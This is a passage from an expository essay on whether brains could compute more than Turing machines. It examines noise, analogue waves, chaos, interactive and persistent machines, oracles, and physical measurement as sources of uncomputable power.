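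The reason is that noise eventually erases anything the network has stored. At each step, whatever state the network is in, noise has some probability c of putting it into a state that doesn't depend on the previous one. The chance that a stored fact survives r steps is therefore at most (1 − c)ʳ. If c is 1% and the network must be right at least 75% of the time, it must give the same answer for any two strings with the same last 69 symbols.

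The theorem may matter much less for a brain than it seems to. Suppose that at each step, noise has an independent 1% chance of wiping each of ten neurons. The chance that it wipes all ten at once is 10⁻²⁰. With that value of c, the proof guarantees forgetting only after about 7 × 10¹⁹ steps, which would take more than two billion years at a thousand steps a second. The network may well forget sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Tasks that depend only on recent symbols, such as recognising strings that end with 0, are also possible with any reliability short of perfection.

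Nobody knows the exact shape of the noise in neurons, so it's unclear whether the stricter theorem applies to them. The weaker one is enough to rule out storing an unlimited tape in the digits of a neuron's value. Noise doesn't limit machines that can keep adding components, though. In 1986 the computer scientist Péter Gács proved that an endless row of simple cells can carry out any computation reliably even if every cell sometimes fails. The row stores its symbols across many cells and keeps correcting them, so no cell has to be precise.

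### Memory as a limit on physical systems

It is unhelpful to describe ten noisy neurons as a finite automaton with 10¹⁷ states, because the automaton's table has at least 10¹⁷ rows. In 2015 Mark Braverman, Jonathan Schneider and Cristóbal Rojas proposed a limit in bits instead, which they called the space-bounded Church–Turing thesis. They defined a system's memory as the most information its state can carry from one moment to the next. For the ten neurons this is about 57 bits.

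Their thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system with s bits of memory using an amount of tape no larger than some fixed power of s, however long the system runs. If that power were three, the ten neurons would require fewer than 200,000 squares of tape. The tape has to hold only the system's present state and some intermediate calculations, much as the halting test for finite devices needs a copy of the device's state and a counter. The simulation can still take an extremely long time.

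Like the physical Church–Turing thesis, this is a claim about nature that mathematics alone can't establish. But Braverman, Schneider and Rojas proved a version of it for noisy systems with a fixed number of continuous quantities. They showed that the share of time such a system spends in each region of its state space over the long run can be computed with little memory. Without noise, this long-run behaviour can be uncomputable even for quite simple systems, because the digits of their quantities can serve as a tape. Their proof concerns closed systems, so it doesn't directly cover a brain that keeps receiving input.

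### A wave with an uncomputable height

Davis's criticism of real-valued weights seems not to apply to an example that Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published in 1981. They considered the standard equation for waves in three dimensions, such as sound. They described an initial wave that a Turing machine can compute to any desired accuracy, and proved that the resulting wave is uncomputable. No weight or other constant in the equation contains the answers.

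A simplified example of this kind uses a wave with the same shape in every direction from a centre:

1. Run all programs a little at a time, and list the ones that stop in the order in which they do so.
2. If the nth program to stop is number k on a list of all programs, put a wrinkle in the initial wave at distance 1 from the centre. Make it 2⁻ⁿ wide, with a slope of 2⁻ᵏ at that distance, so that it changes the wave's height by at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾.
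3. All the wrinkles after the nth together change the height by less than 2⁻ⁿ. A Turing machine can therefore find the initial height anywhere, to any accuracy, by listing enough programs.
4. The slopes at distance 1 add up to a number whose kth binary digit is 1 if program k stops and 0 if it doesn't. This number is uncomputable.
5. Let the wave move inwards at one unit of distance per unit of time. By the wave equation, its height at the centre at time 1 equals the initial height at distance 1 plus the initial slope there, so that height is uncomputable too.

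The usual reply is that the result depends on how one measures the closeness of an approximation. The initial wave counts as computable because a Turing machine can approximate its height. If the approximation must also nearly match the wave's slope everywhere, no Turing machine can produce it, and Davis's remark about uncomputable inputs applies again. Pour-El and Richards themselves showed that if closeness is measured by energy instead, a computable wave always stays computable, and Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong argued in 2002 that waves give no way to build a machine more powerful than Turing's. The uncomputable height in the example occurs at one point at one instant, and a small enough region around it contains hardly any energy.

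The wrinkles also soon become far smaller than an atom, which is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. If the distance from the centre is a metre, the hundredth wrinkle is about 10⁻³⁰ metres wide. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, observe that every proof of undecidability in physics relies on some infinity of this sort, so these proofs establish undecidability in models, not in nature. The example is even less promising for brains, because where a nerve fibre isn't producing an impulse, voltage spreads along it much as heat spreads along a leaky rod, which smooths wrinkles out. Pour-El and Richards proved that heat flow keeps a computable starting temperature computable, even when closeness is measured by the values alone.

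### Chaos and digital arithmetic

A chaotic system magnifies small differences, so even those too small to measure can soon affect what it does. A simple example takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops any whole part and repeats. In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left and drops the one that crosses the point. An observer who only checks whether the number is above or below one half at each step can therefore read off the digits of the starting value one by one.

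In 1995, Siegelmann used this idea to define a machine called the analog shift map and proved that it is as powerful as her networks. At each step, the machine replaces some of the digits near the point according to a table, then shifts the sequence. Some entries in the table may be infinite strings, and the map goes beyond Turing machines only if one of them is uncomputable. Her worked example uses the digits of π, which are computable. She suggested that a particle bouncing among mirrors could carry out such a map, with one of the mirrors shaped to encode the string. She acknowledged that this idealisation assumes an environment without noise. If noise disturbs the number by about one part in 2³⁰, only the first thirty or so digits that the observer reads come from the starting value.

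The science writer Roger Highfield used chaos for a different argument in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (September 2026). He describes work by Bruce Boghosian, Peter Coveney and Hongyan Wang on the same process with various multipliers. When the multiplier is an even whole number, standard computer arithmetic can get the behaviour completely wrong. With other multipliers the results look plausible but can contain large errors, and using more digits doesn't cure the problem. Highfield concludes that nobody should assume a digital machine can reproduce a brain.

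Doubling shows how the failure happens. Starting from exactly 1/3, the values alternate between 2/3 and 1/3 forever. A computer that keeps 24 binary digits stores 1/3 as 0.010101..., cut off at the 24th digit. Each doubling brings in a 0 at the right-hand end, so after 24 doublings every digit is 0 and stays 0. With 53 digits, this takes 53 doublings.

So more digits don't help if their number is fixed in advance, but a Turing machine has no such limit. It can store 1/3 as a fraction and get the right answer after any number of doublings. For a starting value such as π − 3, it can calculate more digits as it needs them. To calculate the value to twenty binary digits after a thousand doublings, it needs the first 1,020 binary digits of π − 3. Chaos makes the calculation longer, but the result is still computable. The smooth equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for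 the nerve impulse also have computable solutions for any finite time, provided that the constants and starting values are computable.

Highfield is writing about consciousness. His evidence is a good reason to distrust careless simulations of brains, but it isn't evidence that brains compute uncomputable functions. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify the claim that consciousness requires some uncomputable ability separately from the claim that it requires analogue processing. Someone could accept the second claim and still hold that a Turing machine can compute everything a brain can.

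A computer can simulate a system even when no general method can predict its long-term behavior. The physicist Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that a particle bouncing among a few mirrors can imitate a Turing machine, so no general method can tell where every such particle will end up. A computer can still follow it bounce by bounce. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, makes the same point with the Game of Life, where no general method can decide whether a pattern will ever settle down, but working out the next step is easy.

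Nobody knows the exact starting values in a real brain, so a simulation of a chaotic one will soon diverge from the original. But noise would also make the original diverge from its own earlier course if it could start again from the same state. A faithful simulation of such a system has to produce possible courses with the right probabilities, as Turing's digital computer did with its answers for π. This is easy for repeated doubling. The computer keeps its 24 digits, but at each step it fills the empty place on the right with a 0 or 1 chosen by coin toss, instead of always a 0. The values then never get stuck at 0, and to within 24 digits their statistics match those of exact doubling from a random starting value.

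## 1997–2012: Senses as input that keeps arriving

A Turing machine receives all its input, a finite string of symbols, before its first step, whereas a brain receives input throughout life, and much of that input depends on what the brain has already done. For example, someone who turns towards a noise sees things they would otherwise have missed. Nobody could write out all of that person's visual input in advance without knowing which way they would turn.

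The computer scientists Dina Goldin and Peter Wegner (2002), in *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, describe this as a contrast between algorithmic and interactive computation. In algorithmic computation, a closed box turns a finite input, complete at the start, into a finite output, available at the end. In interactive computation, input and output continue throughout the run, and each can influence the other. Critics mostly accepted this description but disagreed with Goldin and Wegner's claim that interactive systems can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

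### Chess by copying and the drive home

In *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms*, Wegner (1997) accepted that Turing machines capture algorithms but argued that Church's thesis no longer holds once "computable" includes interaction. A bank's computer can't work out a customer's balance from the request alone, because the balance depends on deposits and withdrawals that the computer can't predict. In an example from Herbert Simon, an ant crossing a beach may follow simple rules and still take a complicated path, because the beach is complicated.

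Wegner's boldest example is a program that only repeats whatever it receives. Someone who knows nothing about chess could use this method against two masters at once, playing Black on one board and White on the other. The master playing White moves first, and the novice copies that move onto the other board, then copies the second master's reply back. The novice wins one game and loses the other, or draws both, so always scores one point out of two. Wegner concluded that the copying program has "richer behavior than Turing machines".

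But the two chess masters choose all the moves, and the copying program would produce none without them. A Turing machine with access to both boards could copy the moves just as well, but in this comparison only the other machine has that access.

Goldin and Wegner's main example, a car that must drive itself home from work, has the same weakness. If the car's computer gets all its input before the journey, it has to work out every steering signal in advance. It would need a map showing every pothole and grain of sand, a perfect weather forecast, and the future movements of every pedestrian. They call the belief that anyone could calculate all this "fatalism". With a video camera, the computer can react to what is in front of it. They conclude that interaction solves a problem that algorithms can't.

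The camera adds information. The first computer fails because it has no information about where the pedestrians will be, and the second would fail too if someone covered the lens. Choosing the next steering signal from the pictures received so far is a calculation like any other, and nothing in the example suggests that a Turing machine couldn't do it.

Wegner also argued more formally that the environment can always add to any finite input written on a tape. He added that there are too many endless input streams to put in a numbered list, so nobody can list everything an interactive machine might do. Both points are true, but the number of possible inputs is a poor measure of what a machine can compute. The copying program handles every one of those streams with two instructions. Also, only a finite part of a stream has arrived at any moment. After twenty binary symbols, for example, the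 machine has received one of 1,048,576 possible beginnings.

### An answering machine

Goldin and colleagues formalized Wegner's idea in *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004). Their persistent Turing machine performs an endless series of ordinary computations. Each starts when the machine reads an input and ends when it produces an output. The machine's work tape keeps its contents from one computation to the next.

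An answering machine that can record, play and erase messages is a simple example:

| Input | Output | Work tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| record "call Ann" | saved | call Ann |
| play | call Ann | call Ann |
| record "buy milk" | saved | call Ann, buy milk |
| play | call Ann, buy milk | call Ann, buy milk |
| erase | erased | blank |
| play | no messages | blank |

The input "play" gets three different outputs, so the output depends on more than the latest input. A deterministic machine without the persistent tape would give the same output for "play" every time. Goldin and colleagues proved that machines without persistence are less expressive in general.

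The output is still a function of the whole history of inputs, and an ordinary Turing machine can compute that function. Given the first four inputs in the table as one finite string, it starts with a blank work tape, works out the first output and the new contents of the tape, does the same for the second input, and so on until it reaches "call Ann, buy milk". *Computation Environments, An Interactive Semantics for Turing Machines* (2012) treats the idea of machines more powerful than Turing's sympathetically, but it also states that persistent machines don't add "noncomputable functions over strings".

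Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, show that a small change turns an ordinary Turing machine into a persistent one. They start with a machine that has one tape for input, one for output and one for working, and replace every instruction to halt with an instruction to return to the starting state. The machine then processes one input after another and keeps what it has written on the working tape. This makes it a persistent Turing machine, but it is still an ordinary Turing machine that never halts. Turing's 1936 machines, which printed digits forever, weren't supposed to halt either.

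### What it means to compute on a stream

The Church–Turing thesis concerns functions with finite inputs, so theorists need a further definition for inputs that never end. The usual one requires each finite part of the output to depend, computably, on a finite part of the input. More exactly, a function F from streams to streams is computable if some Turing machine computes a function f on finite strings with two properties:

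- If the string v continues the string u, then f(v) is either the same as f(u) or continues it. The machine can't take back anything it has already sent.
- For every input stream, the outputs f(u) for longer and longer beginnings u grow into the whole output stream.

For example, after each input symbol, a machine can output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. The input 1, 0, 1, 1 then produces the output 1, 1, 0, 1.

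A function on streams can fail this definition because no finite part of the input is enough to determine the output. Suppose the first output symbol must be 1 if the input ever contains a 1, and 0 if it never does. A machine that has received a thousand 0s might output 0, but if the next symbol is a 1, that output is wrong and the machine can't change it. If the machine keeps waiting and only 0s arrive, it never outputs anything.

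A function can also fail because the dependence, though finite, isn't computable. Suppose that after the nth input symbol, whatever it is, the output must be 1 if the nth program on a numbered list stops and 0 if it doesn't. A machine that did this would solve the halting problem.

Receiving input during the run removes neither obstacle, because a camera doesn't record the whole future and pictures of a road don't contain information about which programs halt.

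An ordinary Turing machine needs only an input port and an output port to compute every function that meets the definition:

1. Wait for a symbol at the input port and add it to a record on the tape.
2. Compute f for the whole record.
3. Send whatever part of the result is new, then go back to step 1.

Conversely, an ordinary Turing machine can take as input a record of everything a machine with ports has received and calculate everything the other machine has sent in response.

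In *Beyond the Turing Limit* (2001), Wiedermann and van Leeuwen studied machines of this kind, which they call interactive Turing machines. At every step the machine reads 0, 1 or a special symbol meaning that nothing has arrived, so its record includes the silences and their lengths. It must also respond to every real symbol within a finite time. They concluded that interaction alone doesn't take a machine past Turing's limit. Interaction extends computation from finite strings to infinite ones, but the way the machine responds remains computable. In their models, a machine passes the limit only when it receives uncomputable advice from outside.

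### When the output changes the next input

None of this requires the input to be independent of the output. Let F be the rule that gives the machine's next output from the inputs so far, and let E be the rule by which the environment chooses its next input from the outputs so far. Once a first input i₁ arrives, the exchange continues like this:

o₁ = F(i₁), i₂ = E(o₁), o₂ = F(i₁, i₂), i₃ = E(o₁, o₂), ...

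The machine has to compute only F, not E. If E is also computable, a single Turing machine that receives no input after it starts can produce both sides of the exchange. If E is uncomputable, the exchange may be uncomputable too, but only because of the environment.

Lance Fortnow's blog post *Principles of Problem Solving* (2006) drew 51 comments on this subject. One commenter compared interaction to cross-examining a witness. A lawyer who can choose each question after hearing the last answer has a clear advantage over one who must submit all twenty questions in advance. If each answer is "yes" or "no", a script that covers every possible conversation needs 1,048,575 questions. No finite script is enough if the answers can be any length.

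This is a good argument for hearing each of the witness's answers before choosing the next question. A Turing machine can do this without storing the script, if the lawyer's rule for choosing the next question is computable. The machine can contain that rule and apply it to the answers as they arrive.

Cockshott and Michaelson describe a similar case with a teletype, which had a keyboard and printer and could also record keystrokes on paper tape. Suppose someone spends years teaching a computer through a teletype, and the tape records every keystroke. If a second, identical computer reads the tape, it goes through the same states as the first and gives the same outputs. Goldin and Wegner had already objected that a recording can't replace the camera on a car, because the pictures from one journey are usually wrong for another. That's true, so the second computer needs a live teacher to learn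 anything new, but it doesn't need to be a different kind of computer.

Turing seems to have shared this view. As Cockshott and Michaelson point out, the machine in his 1950 imitation game answers an interrogator's typed questions, so it is interactive in Wegner's sense. Turing still thought an ordinary digital computer could play the game.

### A row of automata that accepts any language

In 2012 Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin, in *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, published a theorem that seems to contradict all of this. They proved that machines made of very simple interacting parts can accept any set of strings whatever, including sets that no Turing machine accepts. The proof is short:

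1. Choose any set of strings.
2. For each string in the set, build a finite automaton that accepts that string and passes every other string on unchanged.
3. Connect the automata in a row, and give the input to the first one. The row accepts the input if any automaton in it does.

Suppose the set contains the numbers of all programs that stop, and programs 1, 3 and 4 stop but program 2 doesn't. The row then begins with automata for 1, 3 and 4. If the input is 3, the first automaton passes it on and the second accepts it. If the input is 2, the automata pass it along the row forever.

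The theorem is correct, but step 2 builds the answers into the row of automata. Whoever builds the row must already know that program 3 gets an automaton and program 2 doesn't. Wegner and colleagues deny that their machines use uncomputable information, arguing that every part is simple. But in their next remark, they admit that applying the theorem to a standard uncomputable set requires knowing all its strings first, which means solving the halting problem. They are right about that, which makes their denial wrong. The endless row of automata is a table of answers, so it acts as an oracle, like the real-valued weight in Siegelmann and Sontag's network.

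If a computable rule determines which automaton comes next in the row, a Turing machine can build the automata one by one and test the input on each. The row then accepts only sets that a Turing machine can accept. A finite row accepts only a finite set.

Wegner and colleagues also say that their machines can decide membership of any set. The row as described doesn't do this, because it never outputs "no" for 2. An automaton for every string, labelled "yes" or "no", would fix that, but someone would still have to know the labels. Interaction does very little in either version, and an endless printed list of the strings would work equally well. The string enters once, at the front, and moves in one direction, so nothing the row does affects its later input.

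### Senses joined to a finite memory

Real brains have limited memory, so a more realistic model is a finite automaton with an input port and an output port. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen report that such automata can perform exactly the same conversions of input streams into output streams as discrete neural networks. Both can run forever and respond to everything that arrives.

Endless input doesn't give the automaton more states, so it still can't always report whether it has received as many a's as b's.

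Interaction can raise this limit if the automaton can write to its environment and later read back what it wrote, as Wells's person does with a notebook. Such an environment lets a device with finite memory compute more functions, though no computable environment can take it beyond what a Turing machine can compute. Watching a film, by contrast, provides plenty of input but no extra memory.

Input also brings in information that a closed machine can't generate. Cockshott and Michaelson imagine a computer with a blank disk and a startup chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits, or 64 kilobytes. If there is no input, anyone could reconstruct the disk's contents from the chip's program and the number of steps the computer has run. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin measured the information in data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The disk therefore holds little more than 2¹⁹ bits by this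 measure, however large it is. A keyboard or a network connection removes this limit. Cockshott and Michaelson accept that Wegner's distinction has "some practical validity" to the extent that it matches the distinction between machines with and without input.

The difference is large for brains. The human genome has about three billion letters, worth two bits each, for a total of about 6 × 10⁹ bits. The middle estimate of the brain's storage, 2 × 10¹⁵ bits, is more than 300,000 times as much. If a brain ever filled that storage with information in Chaitin's sense, nearly all of it would have to come from outside the genome, through experience or noise. This explains why two people with the same genes can know different things, but it doesn't mean that either computes an uncomputable function.

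### Two meanings of "powerful"

In a comment on Fortnow's post, Goldin observed that critics called the theory either wrong or trivial. She asked how it could be both, and took the disagreement as a sign that there was more to the theory than either side saw.

The theory of interactive machines makes two claims. The first, that the 1936 machine can't receive input while it runs, is true, but the limitation is easily fixed. The second, that interactive machines therefore refute the Church–Turing thesis, is false. Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022), in *Modelling interactive computing systems*, trace much of the confusion to the word "powerful", which can mean that a model computes functions that Turing machines can't, or that it describes more kinds of behaviour. They defend Wegner against some of his critics, arguing that he was describing everything that computers do and wasn't disputing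 what an algorithm can calculate. Their reading is generous, since Wegner wrote that Church's thesis "breaks down", although he added that it holds for algorithms.

A year after Wegner's article, Prasse and Rittgen (1998) pointed out in *Why Church's thesis still holds* that his definition of computability differed from the classical one. They concluded that interaction machines "cannot compute non-recursive functions", meaning functions that Turing machines can't compute (quoted in Ammon, 2009, *Beyond Turing Machines*).

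Fortnow, a complexity theorist, conceded that the single-tape machine doesn't model interaction, multiple processors or programs that alter themselves, but wrote that it can simulate all of them. He also rejected Wegner and Goldin's appeal to Turing's choice machines, since Turing had shown how to replace the operator by trying every sequence of choices. That reply is slightly incomplete, because the machine still needs an input port to learn which choices a particular operator makes.

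In a 2012 blog post, *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson mocked the objection that Turing machines can't interact. He imagined spending a decade arguing that the Church–Turing thesis fails because Turing machines can't toast bread. He replied that you can connect the machine to a toaster if you want toast, just as you can connect it to a communication device if you want interaction. He added that theorists had studied interactive proofs and protocols for decades without needing to abandon Turing's definition.

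The joke about toast works against Wegner's strongest claim, but interaction, unlike toast, has a theory of computation. Vijay D'Silva, who commented on Aaronson's post, agreed that Turing machines can simulate every interactive formalism, but argued that they are a poor language for research on interaction because the details of the encoding hide what is interesting. *Practical intractability* (2012) similarly distinguishes expressing a process well from computing more, and reports the logician Robert Soare's view that Turing's oracle machines already provide a framework for online computing. An oracle machine makes queries during its run, and each query can depend on earlier answers.

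Wegner was also right that many interactive tasks don't consist of computing the value of a function. The logician Giorgi Japaridze's computability logic treats them as games between a machine and its environment. *The Fertile Steppe* (2025) explains that a task is computable in this theory if some machine wins however the environment behaves. *Thoughts on sub-Turing interactive computability* (2024) defines the machine as a Turing machine that can also make moves and follow the game on an extra, read-only tape, and presents the result as a generalisation of the Church–Turing thesis. The novice's copying method meets the standard for computability for the task of scoring one point out of two, because it works against any pair of opponents.

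## 1997 onwards: Whether the senses could supply information no machine can compute

Input that arrives during a run lets a machine compute more than a Turing machine can only if no Turing machine could have produced that input. Nobody has ruled out that nature supplies such input. If light or sound carried an uncomputable pattern, an animal could sense it and act on it. Turing described a machine with such a source in 1939. Since 1997, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether a brain could be a machine of this kind, and how much a measuring instrument could read from such a source.

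### Turing's oracle

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing added one operation to his 1936 machine. The machine can write a question on its tape, between two marker symbols, and enter a special state. An outside source, the oracle, then puts it into one of two other states, meaning "yes" or "no", and the machine goes back to following its ordinary rules. Turing didn't explain how an oracle finds its answers, saying only that it "cannot be a machine". *Alan Turing*, an article on his work, takes this to mean that machines with oracles are only partly mechanical.

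An oracle for the halting problem also settles many other uncomputable questions. For example, to find out whether a program ever prints a 7, a machine can rewrite the program so that it stops as soon as it prints a 7 and loops forever wherever it would otherwise have stopped. The machine then uses the oracle to check whether the rewritten program stops. Logicians use oracles to compare unsolvable problems in this way, without needing to build one. Even a machine with this oracle can't decide which machines with the same oracle stop, because the 1936 argument applies to them too.

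### A brain with an oracle

In 1997 Copeland complained that people who wrote about minds usually considered only three possibilities: the brain is an ordinary computer; it isn't a computer, but a Turing machine could simulate it, as it might simulate a hurricane; or no computer of any kind could simulate it. He added two more. The brain might be a computer that computes more than Turing machines can, or it might be something else that only such a computer could simulate. He argued that nothing known ruled out either possibility and that researchers should build and study models of this kind, but he didn't claim that either was true.

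The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that a theory that explains intelligence must break it down into parts that need no intelligence, and he took this to mean that the simplest parts can do only what a Turing machine can. Copeland replied that a part can be completely mindless and still do something uncomputable. He was right, but this does not show whether any part of a brain does so.

One of his examples is a Turing machine with extra input lines, each of which supplies a new digit at every step. Suppose a machine has one such line, and its digits come from a star that flashes once a second. The nth flash is bright if the nth program on a numbered list stops, and dim if it doesn't. With two instructions, the machine can print 1 for a bright flash and 0 for a dim one. If programs 1, 3 and 4 stop and program 2 doesn't, its output begins 1011. No Turing machine without this input could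 print the whole sequence.

If the same device is pointed at a lighthouse that alternates between bright and dim, it prints 1010 and so on, which is easily computable. The device hasn't changed, so the uncomputability of the earlier output comes from the star. The device only follows the rule "print what you see", and a Turing machine given the same input from the star could do the same.

Copeland would still say that the device computes its output, because he treats computability as relative to a machine's basic operations. This usage is reasonable, and logicians speak of computing relative to an oracle in much the same sense. But the star supplies the only part of the process that a Turing machine can't carry out.

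His harder example, which has no answers hidden in its input, is an imaginary device that stores two numbers as exact electric charges and prints 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. Any program defines a number x whose nth binary digit is 1 if the program stops at its nth step and 0 otherwise. A Turing machine can calculate any finite number of digits of x by running the program. Since x is 0 exactly when the program never stops, a device that could compare x with 0 would solve the halting problem. The weak point is loading the device, because the charge must be right to infinitely many places before the comparison starts, and a machine that supplies the digits one at a time never finishes.

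David Chalmers objected in 1996 that background noise masks every digit beyond some point, so a simulation slightly finer than the noise would do as well as the device. Copeland answered that this assumes the point is fixed. If the noise sometimes falls to new lows, each level might need a new program, and there may be no general method for finding the next one. The reply is logically valid, but it requires noise that keeps falling without limit, which is hard to imagine in a warm, wet brain.

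### Measuring a mass by collisions

Copeland's devices read a quantity exactly and at once. Beggs, Costa and Tucker (2009), in *Limits to measurement in experiments governed by algorithms*, asked what happens when a Turing machine must measure the quantity by experiment. In their example, a particle of unknown mass μ, between 0 and 1 kilogram, sits at rest on a line. The machine chooses a test mass m and fires it at the particle at about one metre per second. The test mass bounces back if m is smaller than μ and carries on forward if m is larger. A flag stands one metre away on each side, and the machine waits to detect which flag the test mass crosses.

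Each shot halves the range in which μ can lie, and so gives one binary digit. At exactly one metre per second, the test mass takes (m + μ)/|m − μ| seconds to reach a flag after the collision. For an unknown mass of 0.7 kilograms, the first six shots go like this:

| Shot | Test mass (kg) | Direction | Digit of μ | Time to reach a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | back | 1 | 6 seconds |
| 2 | 0.75 | forward | 0 | 29 seconds |
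| 3 | 0.625 | back | 1 | 18 seconds |
| 4 | 0.6875 | back | 1 | 111 seconds |
| 5 | 0.71875 | forward | 0 | 76 seconds |
| 6 | 0.703125 | forward | 0 | 449 seconds |

A shot can take more or less time than the one before it, but the shortest possible time doubles with every shot. This is because the nth test mass lies within 2⁻ⁿ of the unknown one, and nearly equal masses separate slowly. The thirtieth shot takes at least 47 years and the fortieth nearly 49,000. If the two masses are exactly equal, the test mass stops and never reaches a flag.

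The machine therefore needs a timer. As *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) describes, the machine pauses while the experiment runs and resumes in a "timeout" state if no result arrives before a deadline. The deadline depends on the length of the question, so the machine can allow more time for later digits.

Some masses cannot be measured within any time limits that a Turing machine can calculate. Suppose the binary digits of μ are a 1, then k zeros, then another 1. The first test mass, one half, is then extremely close to μ, and the shot takes roughly 2ᵏ seconds. Now suppose the digits of μ come in runs whose lengths grow like the "busy beaver" function, which gives the largest number that any Turing machine with n states can print before it stops. This function outgrows every computable function, so any computable time limit eventually becomes too short, and the measurement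 fails after finitely many digits. Beggs and colleagues prove that there are too many such masses to put in a numbered list, even an infinite one, though a mass picked at random is measurable with probability one.

They looked at standard ways of measuring distance, electrical resistance, temperature and several other quantities, and found the same exponential growth in each. They conjecture that it holds for every realistic physical theory. An earlier experiment of theirs is an exception only if it uses a wedge with a perfectly sharp tip. A cannon fires particles at the wedge to locate the tip, and each particle bounces to one side or the other in about the same time, however close to the tip it lands. When they rounded the tip slightly, the exponential delay came back.

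*Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) reports an analysis by Ed Blakey, which found that for some devices the time and other resources needed for measurement matter less than the infinite precision needed to manufacture them.

### Advice

Complexity theorists describe what such an instrument adds in terms of advice, a note that a Turing machine receives along with its input. The note may contain anything, including facts that no machine can calculate, but it may depend only on the input's length, so every input of a hundred symbols comes with the same note. The note's length matters because an exponentially long note could list the right answer for every input of a given length.

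The digits of an unknown mass can serve as the notes. Two limits on their length are important here, both for machines whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length:

- In P/poly, the note's length may also grow like a fixed power of the input's length.
- In P/log⋆, it may grow only like the number of digits needed to write that length down, and each longer note must begin with the shorter ones, so that one endless string can supply them all.

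BPP//log⋆ is like P/log⋆, except that the machine may also toss coins and make occasional mistakes. Beggs and colleagues showed that the two experiments let a machine solve at least these classes of problem:

| Experiment | Exact settings | Error as small as the machine asks for | Fixed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannon and perfectly sharp wedge | P/poly | P/poly | BPP//log⋆ |
| Colliding masses | P/log⋆ | P/log⋆ | BPP//log⋆ |

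All three classes contain uncomputable problems. One example is a version of Siegelmann's halting problem with longer inputs, in which a row of 2ᵏ ones stands for the kth program and the kth digit in the note records whether that program stops. The input for the twentieth program is 1,048,576 ones, and the machine measures the mass to about twenty digits. The input has to be that long only because the machine's time limit depends on its length, and the machine needs the time to wait for the collisions.

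The last column is surprising because a machine with a fixed error can still read digits beyond the first few. Suppose the machine can set the test mass only to within some error ε, and the actual mass in each shot falls at random anywhere in that range. When the test mass is set close to the unknown mass μ, some shots bounce back and others go forward, in a proportion that depends on the exact value of μ. Counting many shots therefore reveals further digits, as tossing a biased coin reveals its bias. In the proof, reading the tenth digit of the hidden message with a 1% chance of error takes about 80 billion shots, and the number of shots rises from digit to digit as steeply as the number of tosses does for the coin.

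This doesn't conflict with Maass and Orponen's theorem that noise reduces a network to a finite automaton. Their noise disturbs everything the network has stored, whereas here it affects only the shots. The mass never changes, the errors follow an exactly known pattern, and a Turing machine with a perfect, endless tape keeps the count, none of which has a counterpart in a brain.

Beggs, Cortez and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying the computational power of stochastic physical oracles*, extended the result to random sources. One example is a radioactive atom watched for a fixed time, whose probability of decaying depends on its half-life. They proved that a source gives a machine exactly the power of BPP//log⋆ if it produces one of two outcomes in a fixed time, with a probability that never changes and depends suitably on one unknown quantity. A receptor in the eye that responds to some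 faint flashes and misses others might fit this description, if its probability of responding never changed. Beggs, Costa and colleagues, in *An Analogue-Digital Church-Turing Thesis*, proposed the same class as the limit of what digital and continuous parts can feasibly compute together, in place of the larger class P/poly that Siegelmann had proposed for neural networks.

None of this explains where an uncomputable mass or half-life would come from. In *The Power of Machines That Control Experiments*, de Brito, Costa and Poças (2022) made the source of the uncomputable information easy to see by fixing the wedge's tip at exactly one half and putting the information in the timer instead. For a question of length k, the timer allows 2k + 1 steps if the kth program stops and 2k if it doesn't. The machine fires a shot that takes slightly more than 2k steps. If the result arrives before the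 deadline, the kth program stops. The machine again reaches P/poly with timers of this kind, but with a timer it can run itself, it solves only what an ordinary Turing machine solves in similar time, so the wedge and cannon add no power of their own.

### Systems that change unpredictably

A machine might also get uncomputable information from changes to the machine itself. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen studied systems that someone or something keeps altering while they run. In one model, a finite automaton reads part of the input, then a larger automaton takes over from the same state, and so on. The sequence of automata need not be computable. In another, modelled on the internet, people can add, remove and reprogram computers at any time. They proved that these systems have exactly the same computational power as an interactive Turing machine with advice.

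They use an example to show how much a little advice can achieve. For each length n, the advice describes the program of that length that runs longest before stopping, when each program gets its own text as input. To find out whether another program of length n stops on its own text, the machine runs the two side by side, one step each in turn. If the program being tested stops first, the answer is "yes". If the program from the advice stops first, the answer is "no", because the one being tested has already outlasted every program of that length that ever stops.

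Wiedermann and van Leeuwen suggest that living organisms and societies are evolving systems of this sort, and they distinguish such changes in the hardware from ordinary learning. Their theorem allows the changes to be uncomputable, but it gives no reason to think that real ones are. They also concede that nobody could use these systems to solve a particular undecidable problem, since the changes are unpredictable and nobody arranges for them to carry the right answers. The systems have extra power only if they run forever, because only finitely many changes happen in any finite time, and a designer could have built them all in at the start.

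### What a finite record can show

If a box or a person answered the first million halting questions correctly, a Turing machine could give the same answers from a table with a million entries. It could also do so knowing only how many of the million programs halt, a number that fits in twenty binary digits. It would run all the programs side by side until that many had halted, and the rest would be the ones that never halt. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but it is a computable method that matches all million answers.

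The answers would also be difficult to check, because watching a program run cannot confirm that it will never stop. Someone may be able to prove this for a particular program, but no method can prove it for every program that never stops.

The same applies to a whole human life. If the senses delivered ten million bits a second for eighty years, the complete record would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ bits. A Turing machine with that record in its table could reproduce everything the person did in response. The table would be useless as a theory of the person, because it couldn't be used to predict anything about a day it didn't include. But since such a table is possible for any finite record, no experiment alone could show that a brain computes an uncomputable function, or rule it out, because every finite record is also the beginning of infinitely many uncomputable sequences.

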